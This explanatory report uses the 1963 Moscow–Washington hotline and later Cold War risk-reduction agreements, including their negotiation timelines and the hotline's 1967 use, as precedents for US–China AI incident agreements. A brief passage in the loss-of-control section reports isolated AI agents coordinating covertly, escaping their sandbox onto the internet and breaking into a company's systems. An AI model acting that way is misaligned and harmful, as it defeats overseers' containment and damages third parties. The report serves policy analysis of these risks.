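# The 1963 Moscow–Washington Hotline and Later Risk-Reduction Agreements as Precedents for US–China Agreements on AI

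## What a risk-reduction agreement is and what an AI takeoff means

A risk-reduction agreement is an agreement between rival states to lower the chance of war by accident or misreading without changing either side's weapons. The best-known example is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, formally the Direct Communications Link. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to create it on 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed text, not speech. The same two governments later promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents (1971), accepted rules for encounters between their navies (1972) and agreed to open two permanent offices for exchanging warnings (1987). The United States and China made a hotline agreement in 1998. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents, meaning events in which an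 AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm.

The value of the older agreements as precedents for a US–China agreement on AI depends heavily on how much time the two countries have to reach one. Some researchers think AI could begin to improve far faster than it does now. If that change took only a year, a hotline that took three years to arrange would be of little use.

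### How two states can stumble into war

Two imaginary countries, Arden and Belmar, are hostile neighbours. Both have long-range missiles, and neither wants a war. One night a fuel fire destroys an Arden missile base. Arden's generals cannot rule out sabotage, so they ready their remaining missiles. Belmar's satellites show the missiles moving but not the reason. Belmar asks for an explanation through its embassy, but the question takes nine hours to reach anyone who can answer it. In the meantime Belmar readies its own missiles as a precaution, and Arden's generals take this as proof that the fire was the first stage of an attack.

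This crisis began with an accident that was misread as a threat, and the misreading persisted because a message was slow. Nobody acted recklessly. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined how a modest initial probability of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, because each side fears what the other side fears. He asked whether two rational players who fully understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

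How often real wars begin this way is disputed. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives misperception a prominent causal role in both world wars and several later conflicts, and points to false alarms that nearly led to a nuclear exchange. The claim is easier to accept for 1914 than for 1939, when Germany deliberately attacked Poland. The difference matters because risk-reduction agreements do not prevent deliberate attacks. If Belmar had been planning an attack all along, a faster line to Arden would not have prevented it, and Belmar might have used the line to deceive Arden.

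### What the agreements contain and what they leave out

Most of these agreements provide a communications line, a duty to send messages, or both. A notification is a message that one side has promised to send the other about a defined event. Some notifications come before planned events. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives two American–Soviet examples: a 1988 agreement requiring at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, and a 1989 agreement requiring at least 14 days' notice of major exercises by strategic forces. Other notifications follow unplanned events. The 1971 agreement requires each side to tell the other "immediately" of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar promise would have obliged Arden to report its fire if the fire met the definition.

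A hotline by itself involves no such duty. When American diplomats argued for one in December 1962, they thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use it, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The line was for emergencies, and each government would decide what counted as one.

Unlike a risk-reduction agreement, an arms treaty that caps missiles has to define a missile, set a number and give each side a way to count the other's, which often means inspectors on military bases. A side that cheats may gain a real advantage. The 1971 *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, published by the U.S. State Department, has no ceilings and no inspections. Its first article leaves each government to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental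 launch "as it deems necessary". A government could still cheat by keeping quiet about an accident, but its rival would then be roughly where it was before the agreement.

This makes the subject easier for enemies to raise with each other. The Dutch institute Clingendael (2020) notes that governments can discuss nuclear risk reduction without first settling whether nuclear weapons have any military or political value. Schelling (2005) writes in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that measures against surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy, so the armed forces may come to support them.

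The boundary between risk reduction and arms control is not clear-cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) cites a definition of arms control that includes "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" for making war less likely or less destructive. By that definition, a hotline is arms control too. Opatowski found that states do not agree on what counts as nuclear risk reduction. Some include nuclear-weapon-free zones and the governance of new technology, while others mean a narrow set of tools. Several governments, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, have voiced concern that risk reduction could distract from disarmament or replace it. The narrow meaning is more useful for measuring how quickly states reach agreements, because a category that also included missile cuts would mix agreements of very different difficulty.

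### Why a signature can be enough

American law also distinguishes treaties from executive agreements. A treaty binds the United States only after two-thirds of the Senate has consented (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*), while a president can bring an executive agreement into force without a Senate vote on ratification. Most American international agreements are executive agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* reports that treaties requiring Senate consent account for less than 7 percent of the total since the Second World War era.

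A president still needs legal authority, for which the State Department recognises three sources that can be combined: an earlier treaty that the Senate approved, a statute, and the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes these sources and also the non-binding instrument, which records a political commitment but creates no legal duty. A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding, since governments have used "memorandum of understanding" for both kinds. Congress does not vote on non-binding instruments. However, a 1972 law requires the State Department to report executive agreements to Congress, and since 2022 this duty has also covered significant non-binding instruments, except those that rest on the Defense Department's authority.

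The time saved can be large. The 1971 accidents agreement and the 1987 agreement on warning offices both entered into force on the day they were signed. So did the 1988 agreement on missile launches, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. START I, a treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, was signed in 1991 but did not enter into force until late 1994, partly because the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, START II, was signed in 1993 and never entered into force.

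Shoker and colleagues discuss confidence-building measures, a broader category that includes hotlines, notifications and voluntary steps by one side. They argue that these informal measures are easier to negotiate than formal treaties, can start small and can adapt as technology changes, but that states can also discard them more easily.

### Four ways to measure how long an agreement took

An agreement passes through several stages and can move quickly through one and slowly through the next, so no single figure describes its speed. The table divides the process into four intervals and applies them to two cases: the addition of facsimile machines to the hotline, with dates from FAS, and the creation of the warning offices, or Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with dates from the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. A trigger event is the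 crisis or accident that participants or historians credit with prompting an agreement.

| Interval | From | To | Hotline facsimile, signed July 1984 | Risk reduction centres, signed September 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger to proposal | Trigger event | First formal proposal | No single trigger event | No single trigger event |
| Waiting time | First formal proposal | Other side agrees to negotiate | About 3 months | At least 11 months |
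| Negotiating time | Agreement to negotiate | Signature | About 11 months | About 11 months |
| Set-up time | Signature | Arrangement works in practice | 1½ to 2½ years | 6½ months |

Both negotiations lasted about eleven months, but the two cases have little else in common. President Reagan proposed the facsimile upgrade in May 1983, after a study ordered by Congress, and talks opened in Moscow that August. The machines did not enter operation until 1986. For the centres, the delay came before formal negotiations. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 only that experts should explore the idea, and did not commit to formal negotiations until October 1986. The negotiators met on only three days, 13 January and 3–4 May 1987. Experts had held two informal meetings during the delay, and some of the real bargaining may have happened there.

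The delay between legal force and working equipment was even longer for the hotline's satellite link. The two governments signed the agreement on the link on 30 September 1971, and it came into force at once, but the satellite circuits did not begin working until January 1978, more than six years later. How long the agreement took therefore depends heavily on whether one counts to its signature or to the first usable circuit.

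The first interval can be negative. The United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962, six months before the Cuban missile crisis, as part of a much larger disarmament plan. A trigger event may therefore revive an old proposal or prompt a new one, and the measured speed depends on which proposal is used as the starting point.

### AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. Many researchers call this, or its most extreme form, an "intelligence explosion." *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes it as an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less.

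The mechanism is a feedback loop. As AI systems take over more research tasks and do them faster, a company in effect gains more researchers. This larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved program in its research almost immediately, whereas better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction.

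The loop could slow because easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Economists express the first problem as a number, r, for the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress gradually fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates as long as r stays above 1 and no other bottleneck slows it.

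*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether such an explosion is possible. Researchers also use the word "takeoff" in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts a gradual takeoff, in which improvements are continuous and visible from outside, with a rapid one that could finish inside AI laboratories before it had much effect on the wider economy. A rapid takeoff is harder for two rival governments to manage, because each would have to guess what the other's laboratories had achieved.

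### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on whether it has to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compare several. Researchers meeting in Singapore described it as having "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat the loss as necessarily irreversible. A US Senate bill has a broader definition, which would include a system that goes beyond the scope its operators intended. Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale that runs from deviations people can contain fairly easily, through damaging events they can contain only with difficulty, to human extinction.

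The choice affects how useful a warning line is. If two governments promise to report only a permanent loss of control, the warning will come too late, but if they promise to report every deviation, minor faults will fill the line. An incident in 2026 fell between these extremes. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

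### Why the speed of agreements matters

People who worry about a takeoff care about the four intervals because diplomacy would have to keep up with the technology. If a year's progress in AI came to take a month, AI would make eleven years of ordinary progress during an eleven-month negotiation. The danger could easily have changed by the time the negotiators finished carefully defining it. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and conclude that governments must prepare in advance. The preparations they recommend include confidence-building measures such as sharing information about incidents.

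They also describe a danger close to the one in Arden and Belmar. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals, seeing this coming, might threaten or take action first. A government that proposed a warning line only after a frightening event would have to wait, negotiate and set up the line while that fear was growing. With a line already working, it would only need to send a message and have the other side believe it.

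Governments would be under less pressure if the takeoff were slow or narrow. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI may surpass people in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in most others, and that laboratory experiments and supply chains would slow even very capable systems. Governments might then have several years to agree, and the pace of the 1980s could be fast enough.

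## How the Moscow–Washington hotline was agreed

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, 306 days after the Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. American and Soviet diplomats had been discussing ways to prevent an accidental war since 1954, and by July 1962, before the crisis, both governments had formally proposed better communications between their leaders. They still disagreed about whether they could agree on such a link separately from their much larger plans for disarmament.

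### Proposals before the crisis

In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, according to the State Department history that Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reproduces. The early safeguards concerned troops rather than communications. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet first deputy premier, later explained the reasoning behind his government's 1955 proposals. A country could not attack without calling up soldiers, moving trains and gathering aircraft at its major airfields, so a system for watching these movements would give warning. Missiles weakened this reasoning because a crew could launch one without these preparations. Mikoyan added that the Soviet answer was to abolish missiles in the first stage of disarmament.

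In 1958, Western governments initiated a Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack in Geneva. It recessed without conclusive results but encouraged technical research. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the idea of a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders to the same year, though nothing came of it then.

Thomas Schelling, whose 1958 essay described how each side's fear of attack could feed the other's, was one of several people who suggested a link. He thought it could help limit or end a war as well as prevent one. In passages that Miller quotes, Schelling pointed out that two enemies who wanted to keep a war limited would have to agree on the limits, and that talking becomes hardest once fighting starts. They might reach an understanding tacitly, through what each side refrained from doing, but they couldn't count on it. He thought that ending an unintended nuclear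 war would also depend on communication, and would be harder and more important than any other problem a modern country had faced. He concluded that the equipment "may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide" it.

Schelling gave some of the credit for official interest to a thriller, Peter George's *Red Alert* (1958), in which a rogue American general launches an attack on the Soviet Union. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, also campaigned for a link. He pestered both main candidates in the 1960 presidential election, Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy, and pressed the idea on the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, when Khrushchev visited the United States. Gerard Smith, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, made a similar proposal, but objections from others in the department, the American military and the Kremlin held it up.

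By April 1961 American intelligence analysts had studied the idea in some detail. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a draft memorandum for the agency's director, considers what a president could usefully say to Khrushchev if radar or spies picked up signs of an attack. Asking whether an attack was under way would be pointless, since Khrushchev's word "would be no assurance". The president could instead describe the signs and announce that American bombers were taking off as a precaution. Khrushchev might then call off an attack if he had ordered one. Otherwise he would probably see the American alert as defensive, and he could put his own forces on alert too. Either way, both sides would have an alternative to striking first.

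The analysts also thought a hotline would be useful in the unlikely case that a missile or bomber escaped control. A government warned of a single stray weapon would probably believe the warning, because nobody planning a surprise attack would begin with one weapon and announce it.

They also had serious doubts. A leader often would not immediately know why his own forces had done something alarming, and could offer only general assurances of peaceful intent, which an attacker would offer too. Governments in a crisis also tend to keep their intentions vague to keep opponents cautious, and a direct line would allow one leader to demand answers that the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might use the line for improvised summit talks, or complain on it whenever an American military aircraft flew near Soviet territory.

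The analysts nevertheless expected Khrushchev to favour the idea, partly for the prestige it would bring him. They expected more trouble from allies. China would be suspicious of a private Soviet–American connection, and the West German and French leaders, Konrad Adenauer and Charles de Gaulle, might think the two superpowers were taking over decisions that belonged to NATO. Consulting NATO beforehand could probably prevent the worst of the allied objections.

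Formal proposals soon followed. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that included advance notice of military movements, observation posts, and a commission to study other risks, among them "failure of communication". The United States went further on 18 April 1962, when it submitted an outline for a disarmament treaty that called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The outline went to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a new forum in Geneva with five NATO members, five members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries.

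The first Soviet draft treaty, submitted that March, had no provision on accidental war. On 16 July the Soviet delegation added one, worded very closely to the American version, for improved communications between heads of government and with the Secretary-General. But the State Department history describes the Soviet measures as "not separable from the rest of the Soviet program". Moscow was offering the link only as part of general and complete disarmament, which neither government was close to reaching.

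Kennedy showed no urgency either. On 23 July, three months before the missile crisis, a reporter asked him whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Realtime 1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev* reports that he did not think communications were the problem at that time, and that he saw the problem as "a difference of viewpoint". A formal American proposal for a link was already on the table in Geneva.

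### How messages travelled in October 1962

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He and Khrushchev then conducted much of the bargaining by letter.

The letters traveled slowly. The State Department had no direct line even to its own embassy in Moscow, as Realtime 1960s notes, and sent most urgent messages by commercial cable and radio. It seldom used the telephone because anybody could listen in, while cables could be sent in code. A letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy had to reach the embassy, where staff encoded it before a commercial carrier transmitted it to Washington for clerks to decode. It also had to be translated, and a long letter took longer at every step.

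Khrushchev's letter of 26 October was about 3,000 words long, and the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it. It outlined a settlement in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. Before Washington answered, a second, tougher letter arrived, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy and his advisers now had two contradictory letters and, as Miller recounts, had to make decisions by guessing what Moscow wanted.

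Official messages typically took about six hours, and Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken "as long as seven hours". *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) gives more than twelve hours for a long letter from Khrushchev at the height of the crisis. That figure includes translation as well as transmission, so it does not conflict with the shorter ones.

Both leaders began to avoid the diplomatic channel. Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's second letter and, on 28 October, his announcement that the missiles would leave Cuba. Kennedy replied publicly the same day, saying that he had not yet received the official text. Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained why in an off-the-record talk on 22 November. According to notes held by the National Security Archive (1962), he said that communications "simply could not take place through private channels" at the pace of events.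 He also said that there had been no time for detailed negotiation, and that the letters exchanged on 27 and 28 October had left "all sorts of impressions" about what each side had agreed to.

Soviet diplomats in Washington were no better equipped. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled in his memoirs that his embassy sent coded telegrams through Western Union, which sent a bicycle messenger to collect them. The embassy had no way to ensure that the messenger rode straight back to the office. Some messages went through a television correspondent because this was quicker than the official route.

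White House advisers believed that faster communications could have ended the crisis sooner. They were probably right about the last few days, when both leaders wanted a way out and were losing hours to slow cables. But slow communication was not the reason the missiles were in Cuba, and in that respect Kennedy's remark in July still held. The confusion may even have helped a little. Kennedy chose to answer the terms of the friendlier letter in public and deal with the Turkish missiles privately, which would have been harder if Khrushchev had been waiting on a direct line for a yes or no. Miller argues more generally that speed and clarity can be unwelcome when ambiguity would let one side back down without humiliation.

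### From the crisis to a signature

The table divides the 306 days into the four intervals that the previous section defined.

| Date | Step | Interval that ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 1962 | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal of the missiles | – | – |
| 12 December 1962 | United States submits a working paper in Geneva | Trigger to proposal | 45 |
| 5 April 1963 | Soviet Union accepts the idea of a link | Waiting time | 114 |
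| 20 June 1963 | Both governments sign the memorandum | Negotiating time | 76 |
| 30 August 1963 | The line opens | Set-up time | 71 |

The longest part of the process was the wait for a Soviet answer. Moscow accepted 352 days after the United States first proposed the hotline in April 1962, and the Cuban Missile Crisis fell roughly midway through that period.

The crisis left both leaders more willing to talk about arms control, and they said so in their last letters to each other. Kennedy wrote that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger," the two countries could make real progress, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, on arms control in the Kennedy years. But the two sides still disagreed about whether to negotiate small measures separately.

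Rusk raised that disagreement with Mikoyan on 30 November, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, November 30, between Rusk and Mikoyan*. Mikoyan had expressed Soviet concern about an American attack on Cuba. Rusk replied that the Americans had been just as concerned about the missiles there, and suggested that measures against surprise attack might ease both worries. Because general disarmament was very complicated, he proposed taking a few steps first, which he called a "kindergarten stage". Mikoyan protested that the two of them were adults, then asked whether Rusk was bringing up separate items out of despair about general disarmament. Rusk answered that certain steps could be separated from the package, and gave as examples a nuclear-free zone in Latin America and a ban on transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. He did not mention a hotline. Mikoyan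 gave no direct reply and did not return to the question.

Twelve days later the United States put the same approach in writing in a working paper for the Geneva committee. *Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication* proposed several measures that governments could adopt together or separately. The United States argued that people under pressure easily see hostile intent in an accident or an unauthorised act, that such "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response", and that a link between capitals would give the other side a chance to explain. It suggested keeping the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis that directly threatened one of the two countries and was moving too quickly for normal consultation.

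During the 114 days that followed, most of the arms control effort in both capitals went into negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but the talks were stuck on inspections. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that he would accept two to four inspections a year on Soviet territory, the number he believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. Dean's two conversations on the subject had been informal, with no interpreter present. In March, American officials were still trying to clear up the misunderstanding.

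On 5 April 1963 the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced at a full session of the conference that his government accepted the link. Moscow thus dropped its condition that improved communications had to come with the rest of its disarmament programme. The State Department history mentions no Soviet demand in return.

American diplomatic records do little to explain the change. The State Department's summary of its volume on arms control does not mention the hotline, which suggests that senior officials in Washington spent much less time on it than on the test ban. The most likely explanation is that the crisis had made the need for a link obvious, and the link required almost no concessions from Moscow. It involved no inspections, the issue that had stalled the test ban talks. The Geneva conference also badly needed a success. The first draft of its report to the United Nations,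 written that same week, recorded no progress on anything. Tsarapkin called the agreement in principle on a hotline the only positive achievement of the conference's first year, according to an Associated Press story in the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*.

Formal talks opened on 9 April, four days after the acceptance. Tsarapkin met the American delegate, Charles Stelle, at the American delegation's headquarters. The two men were already co-chairmen of the conference, so neither government had to appoint a negotiator or find a place to meet.

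The main political question still open was whether other countries could join. British officials hinted that they would like to take part "at an appropriate time". The Americans were unenthusiastic because they thought that if Britain joined, other countries, especially France, would ask to join too, and the hot line could become a much less valuable "hot network". Stelle and Tsarapkin kept the talks to two countries. The idea had narrowed steadily. In April 1962 the American proposal covered heads of government in general and the UN Secretary-General, in December it referred to links between major capitals, and the final agreement connected only Moscow and Washington.

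Most of the remaining work was technical, and the Associated Press expected both delegates to call in telecommunications experts. One important choice was between speech and text. *Time* reported that Kennedy preferred a teleprinter, a machine that sends typed text over a wire, to a telephone because he feared that a few heated words might lead to war. Text also gave a leader time to consult advisers and avoided the kind of confusion that Dean's unrecorded conversations had caused. Electrospaces (2012) points out that the red telephone shown in films and campaign advertisements never existed.

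The crisis gave the two governments a reason to stop waiting for general disarmament, but the idea, the wording and the forum for the link were all in place by July 1962. Without the crisis, the link would probably have remained an uncontroversial clause in two treaties that nobody expected to sign. The earlier work also mattered, because the United States could hardly have had a proposal ready 45 days after the crisis without it, and the idea would have been unfamiliar to Soviet officials. The 306 days are therefore a fair measure of how long it took to finish and build something that both governments had already thought about, but a poor guide to how long two rivals would need if they began to think about it only after a crisis.

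### What the two governments signed

Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it entered into force that day. The main text, which FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reproduces, is three short paragraphs long. The two governments agreed to establish a direct link "for use in time of emergency" and to do so "as soon as technically feasible". Each government was responsible for the arrangements on its own territory and had to keep the link working continuously and deliver any incoming message promptly to its head of government.

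These duties concern the operation of the link, and the memorandum doesn't oblige a leader to answer a message or to tell the truth. To write rules on how leaders should use the link, negotiators would have had to imagine future crises and argue about how each side should behave in them, and they might not have finished in 76 days.

The annex has seven numbered paragraphs and is much more specific. It provides for two circuits, and the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* lists their routes. The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. It was duplex, so messages could travel in both directions at once. The Atlantic section used TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable, according to the Crypto Museum. The other circuit was a radio link from Washington to Moscow through Tangier in Morocco. Operators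 used it to coordinate their work, and it would carry the leaders' messages if the cable failed. The annex required equipment at both ends for switching quickly between the circuits.

Each leader would write in his own language, and the receiving side would translate. Each end therefore needed machines for both alphabets. The Soviet Union agreed to give the United States four sets of Russian teleprinter equipment in return for four English sets. The sets came with special tools, instructions and a year's supply of spare parts, and neither side paid for what it received.

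Encryption was potentially the most delicate matter, because each government wanted to keep outsiders from reading the messages without revealing anything about its own codes to the other. They used a one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a long string of random characters, called a key, and never reuses any part of it. A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off signals, which can be written as ones and zeros. The encoding machine compares each signal with the matching one on a tape of random key, and transmits a 0 if the two are the same and a 1 if they differ. For example, if the character is 10110 and the key is 01101, the machine transmits 11011. At the other end, the same comparison with an identical tape turns 11011 back into 10110. An eavesdropper without the tape learns nothing about the character, because every possible character is equally likely to have produced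 11011.

The method is unbreakable if the key is truly random, stays secret and is used only once. It requires no secret machinery, so the negotiators could choose a Norwegian-built device, the ETCRRM II. The United States supplied four sets for the Moscow end, and the Soviet Union paid for them. Each government made the key tapes for its outgoing messages and sent copies through the other side's embassy in its own capital. American tapes, for example, went through the Soviet embassy in Washington.

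The annex also divided the costs. The United States paid to lease the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the section from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the cost of the section from London to Helsinki equally. Each side paid for its own transmissions on the radio circuit, so neither had to pay the other.

A 1963 *New York Times* report, quoted by Dead Presidents Daily (2007), describes how a message from Kennedy would reach Moscow. It would first go to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where an operator would type it on a teleprinter that also punched it into a paper tape. After checking the typed copy against the original, staff would feed the tape into a transmitter, and a scrambling device would encode the message as it left. In Moscow, a device would decode the message and a teleprinter would print it. Soviet sources placed that teleprinter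 in the Kremlin near Khrushchev's office, though other accounts placed it in the Communist Party's headquarters across the square. The Soviet sources also said that staff could send Khrushchev copies wherever he was, according to Realtime 1960s' *Moscow Washington Hot Line Up and Running*. In 1961, CIA analysts had doubted that Khrushchev, when away from his office, could be reached as easily as an American president.

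Delivering and testing equipment took most of the 71 days of set-up. The American teleprinters reached Moscow in July and the Soviet ones Washington in August. On 26 August, after exchanging test messages, technicians declared the line working. The line officially opened on 30 August. That day Washington sent a typist's test sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog, which a Soviet diplomat later asked the American secretary of state to explain.

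The two governments moved quickly largely because the design was modest. They leased existing circuits, bought a commercially available encryption device and followed published international standards for telegraph equipment. Later improvements that relied on satellites took far longer.

### The Republican objection

Kennedy had argued for the link in a speech at American University in Washington ten days before the agreement was signed. He said it would help both sides avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions" in a crisis. Kennedy's *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward".

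In its 1964 election platform, the Republican Party accused the Kennedy administration of seeking accommodation with communism "without adequate safeguards" and of offending allies by giving a hotline to "a sworn enemy" before any friendly country had one. It also compared the administration's general course to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France allowed Hitler to take part of Czechoslovakia.

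The complaint about safeguards was weak. The United States had given up no weapons and no freedom of action, and it could ignore any message it did not believe. Even if the Soviet Union had acted in complete bad faith, the United States would have lost the money it spent on some teleprinters and half of a cable lease, and it would have risked being deceived through one more channel.

The complaint about allies had more substance. CIA analysts had predicted the resentment in 1961, and American officials had then kept Britain out of the talks. Still, the British government had supported the idea from the start, and Washington began with Moscow for the reason Kennedy had given at American University. The link was meant to prevent a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which a line to London could not have done. Britain and France evidently saw the value of a hotline to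 an enemy, since both had their own to Moscow by 1967. The Republicans never had a chance to vote on the hotline, because the memorandum had taken effect on signature, without going to the Senate.

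## How the hotline has been used since 1963

For almost four years after it opened, the hotline carried only test messages. Its first substantive message arrived on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours (State Department Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Leaders have used it rarely since then. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 11 known episodes during the Cold War, while *Will Moscow-Washington nuclear hotline be put into use again?* (Simon) gives a figure of about 18 uses. The line has delivered urgent messages within minutes and cleared up some misunderstandings, but it has also carried threats, and nobody can show that it prevented a war.

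### The war of June 1967

The crisis began on 12 May 1967, when the Soviet Union gave Egypt false information that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. President Lyndon Johnson and Aleksei Kosygin, who had succeeded Khrushchev as Soviet premier, exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels on 27 and 28 May, but neither used the hotline as the danger grew.

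Israel attacked on 5 June. Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59 that morning. He called for an immediate end to the fighting and urged the United States to "exert appropriate influence" on Israel. Johnson replied within an hour, in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, that he would use all his influence to stop the fighting and would support action in the UN Security Council. By 10 June the two leaders had exchanged 19 messages. A twentieth transmission repeated a telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister.

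Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders drafted their first hotline message of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war before the fighting began, to gain time for their Arab allies. The message mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had already been involved for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the hotline equipment beforehand and asked how it worked. They concede that Moscow may have been working from outdated news, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

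On 6 June a hotline message clearly made a difference. Soviet newspapers were accusing the United States of taking part in the Israeli attack. American diplomats had already complained, with little effect. Johnson then complained directly to Kosygin, pointing out that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American aircraft had joined the fighting against Egypt, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the ships had reported, so American officials kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already checked and dropped.

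The same day, Soviet diplomats at the United Nations had to negotiate the ceasefire, but their instructions from Moscow travelled much more slowly than the leaders' messages. A Soviet deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned New York on an open line, ignoring the usual security precautions, to say that new orders were coming. A fast link between leaders achieves little if the officials who must act on its messages are slow. A warning about an AI incident could have the same problem if engineers needed days to work out what had happened.

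On 8 June Israeli forces attacked and damaged a US Navy ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt, which had broken off relations with Washington, and told Johnson that he had done so. The next day Rusk told senators that this use of the hotline was "the purpose for which it was invented", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

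### Kosygin's warning and the Sixth Fleet

By 10 June all sides had accepted a ceasefire, but Israeli troops were still advancing in Syria, the Soviet Union's most valued ally in the region. Kosygin sent his next message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, and Johnson had an English translation by 9:05, according to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages had taken hours.

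In the message, Kosygin warned of a clash that could end in "a grave catastrophe" and said that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the White House Situation Room and checked that the Russian text contained the word "military", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*.

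Johnson replied at 9:39. In their messages that morning, the Americans assured Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire, was about to stop fighting and did not intend to occupy Damascus. Kosygin answered that Johnson's information about the end of Israeli military action in Syria "is not borne out". The United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, so Johnson could not easily check what was happening there. Miller points out that a president who seems uninformed or dishonest does little to build confidence, and Kosygin complained repeatedly that Israel's behaviour did not match Johnson's words.

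Johnson made his threat with ships rather than on the hotline. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force in the Mediterranean, east. Thompson and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, supported the move. Johnson ordered the fleet, which the Americans had deliberately kept away from the war until then, closer to the Syrian coast, in McNamara's words "to signal our determination". Meanwhile, another official left the meeting to press Israel's ambassador for a ceasefire.

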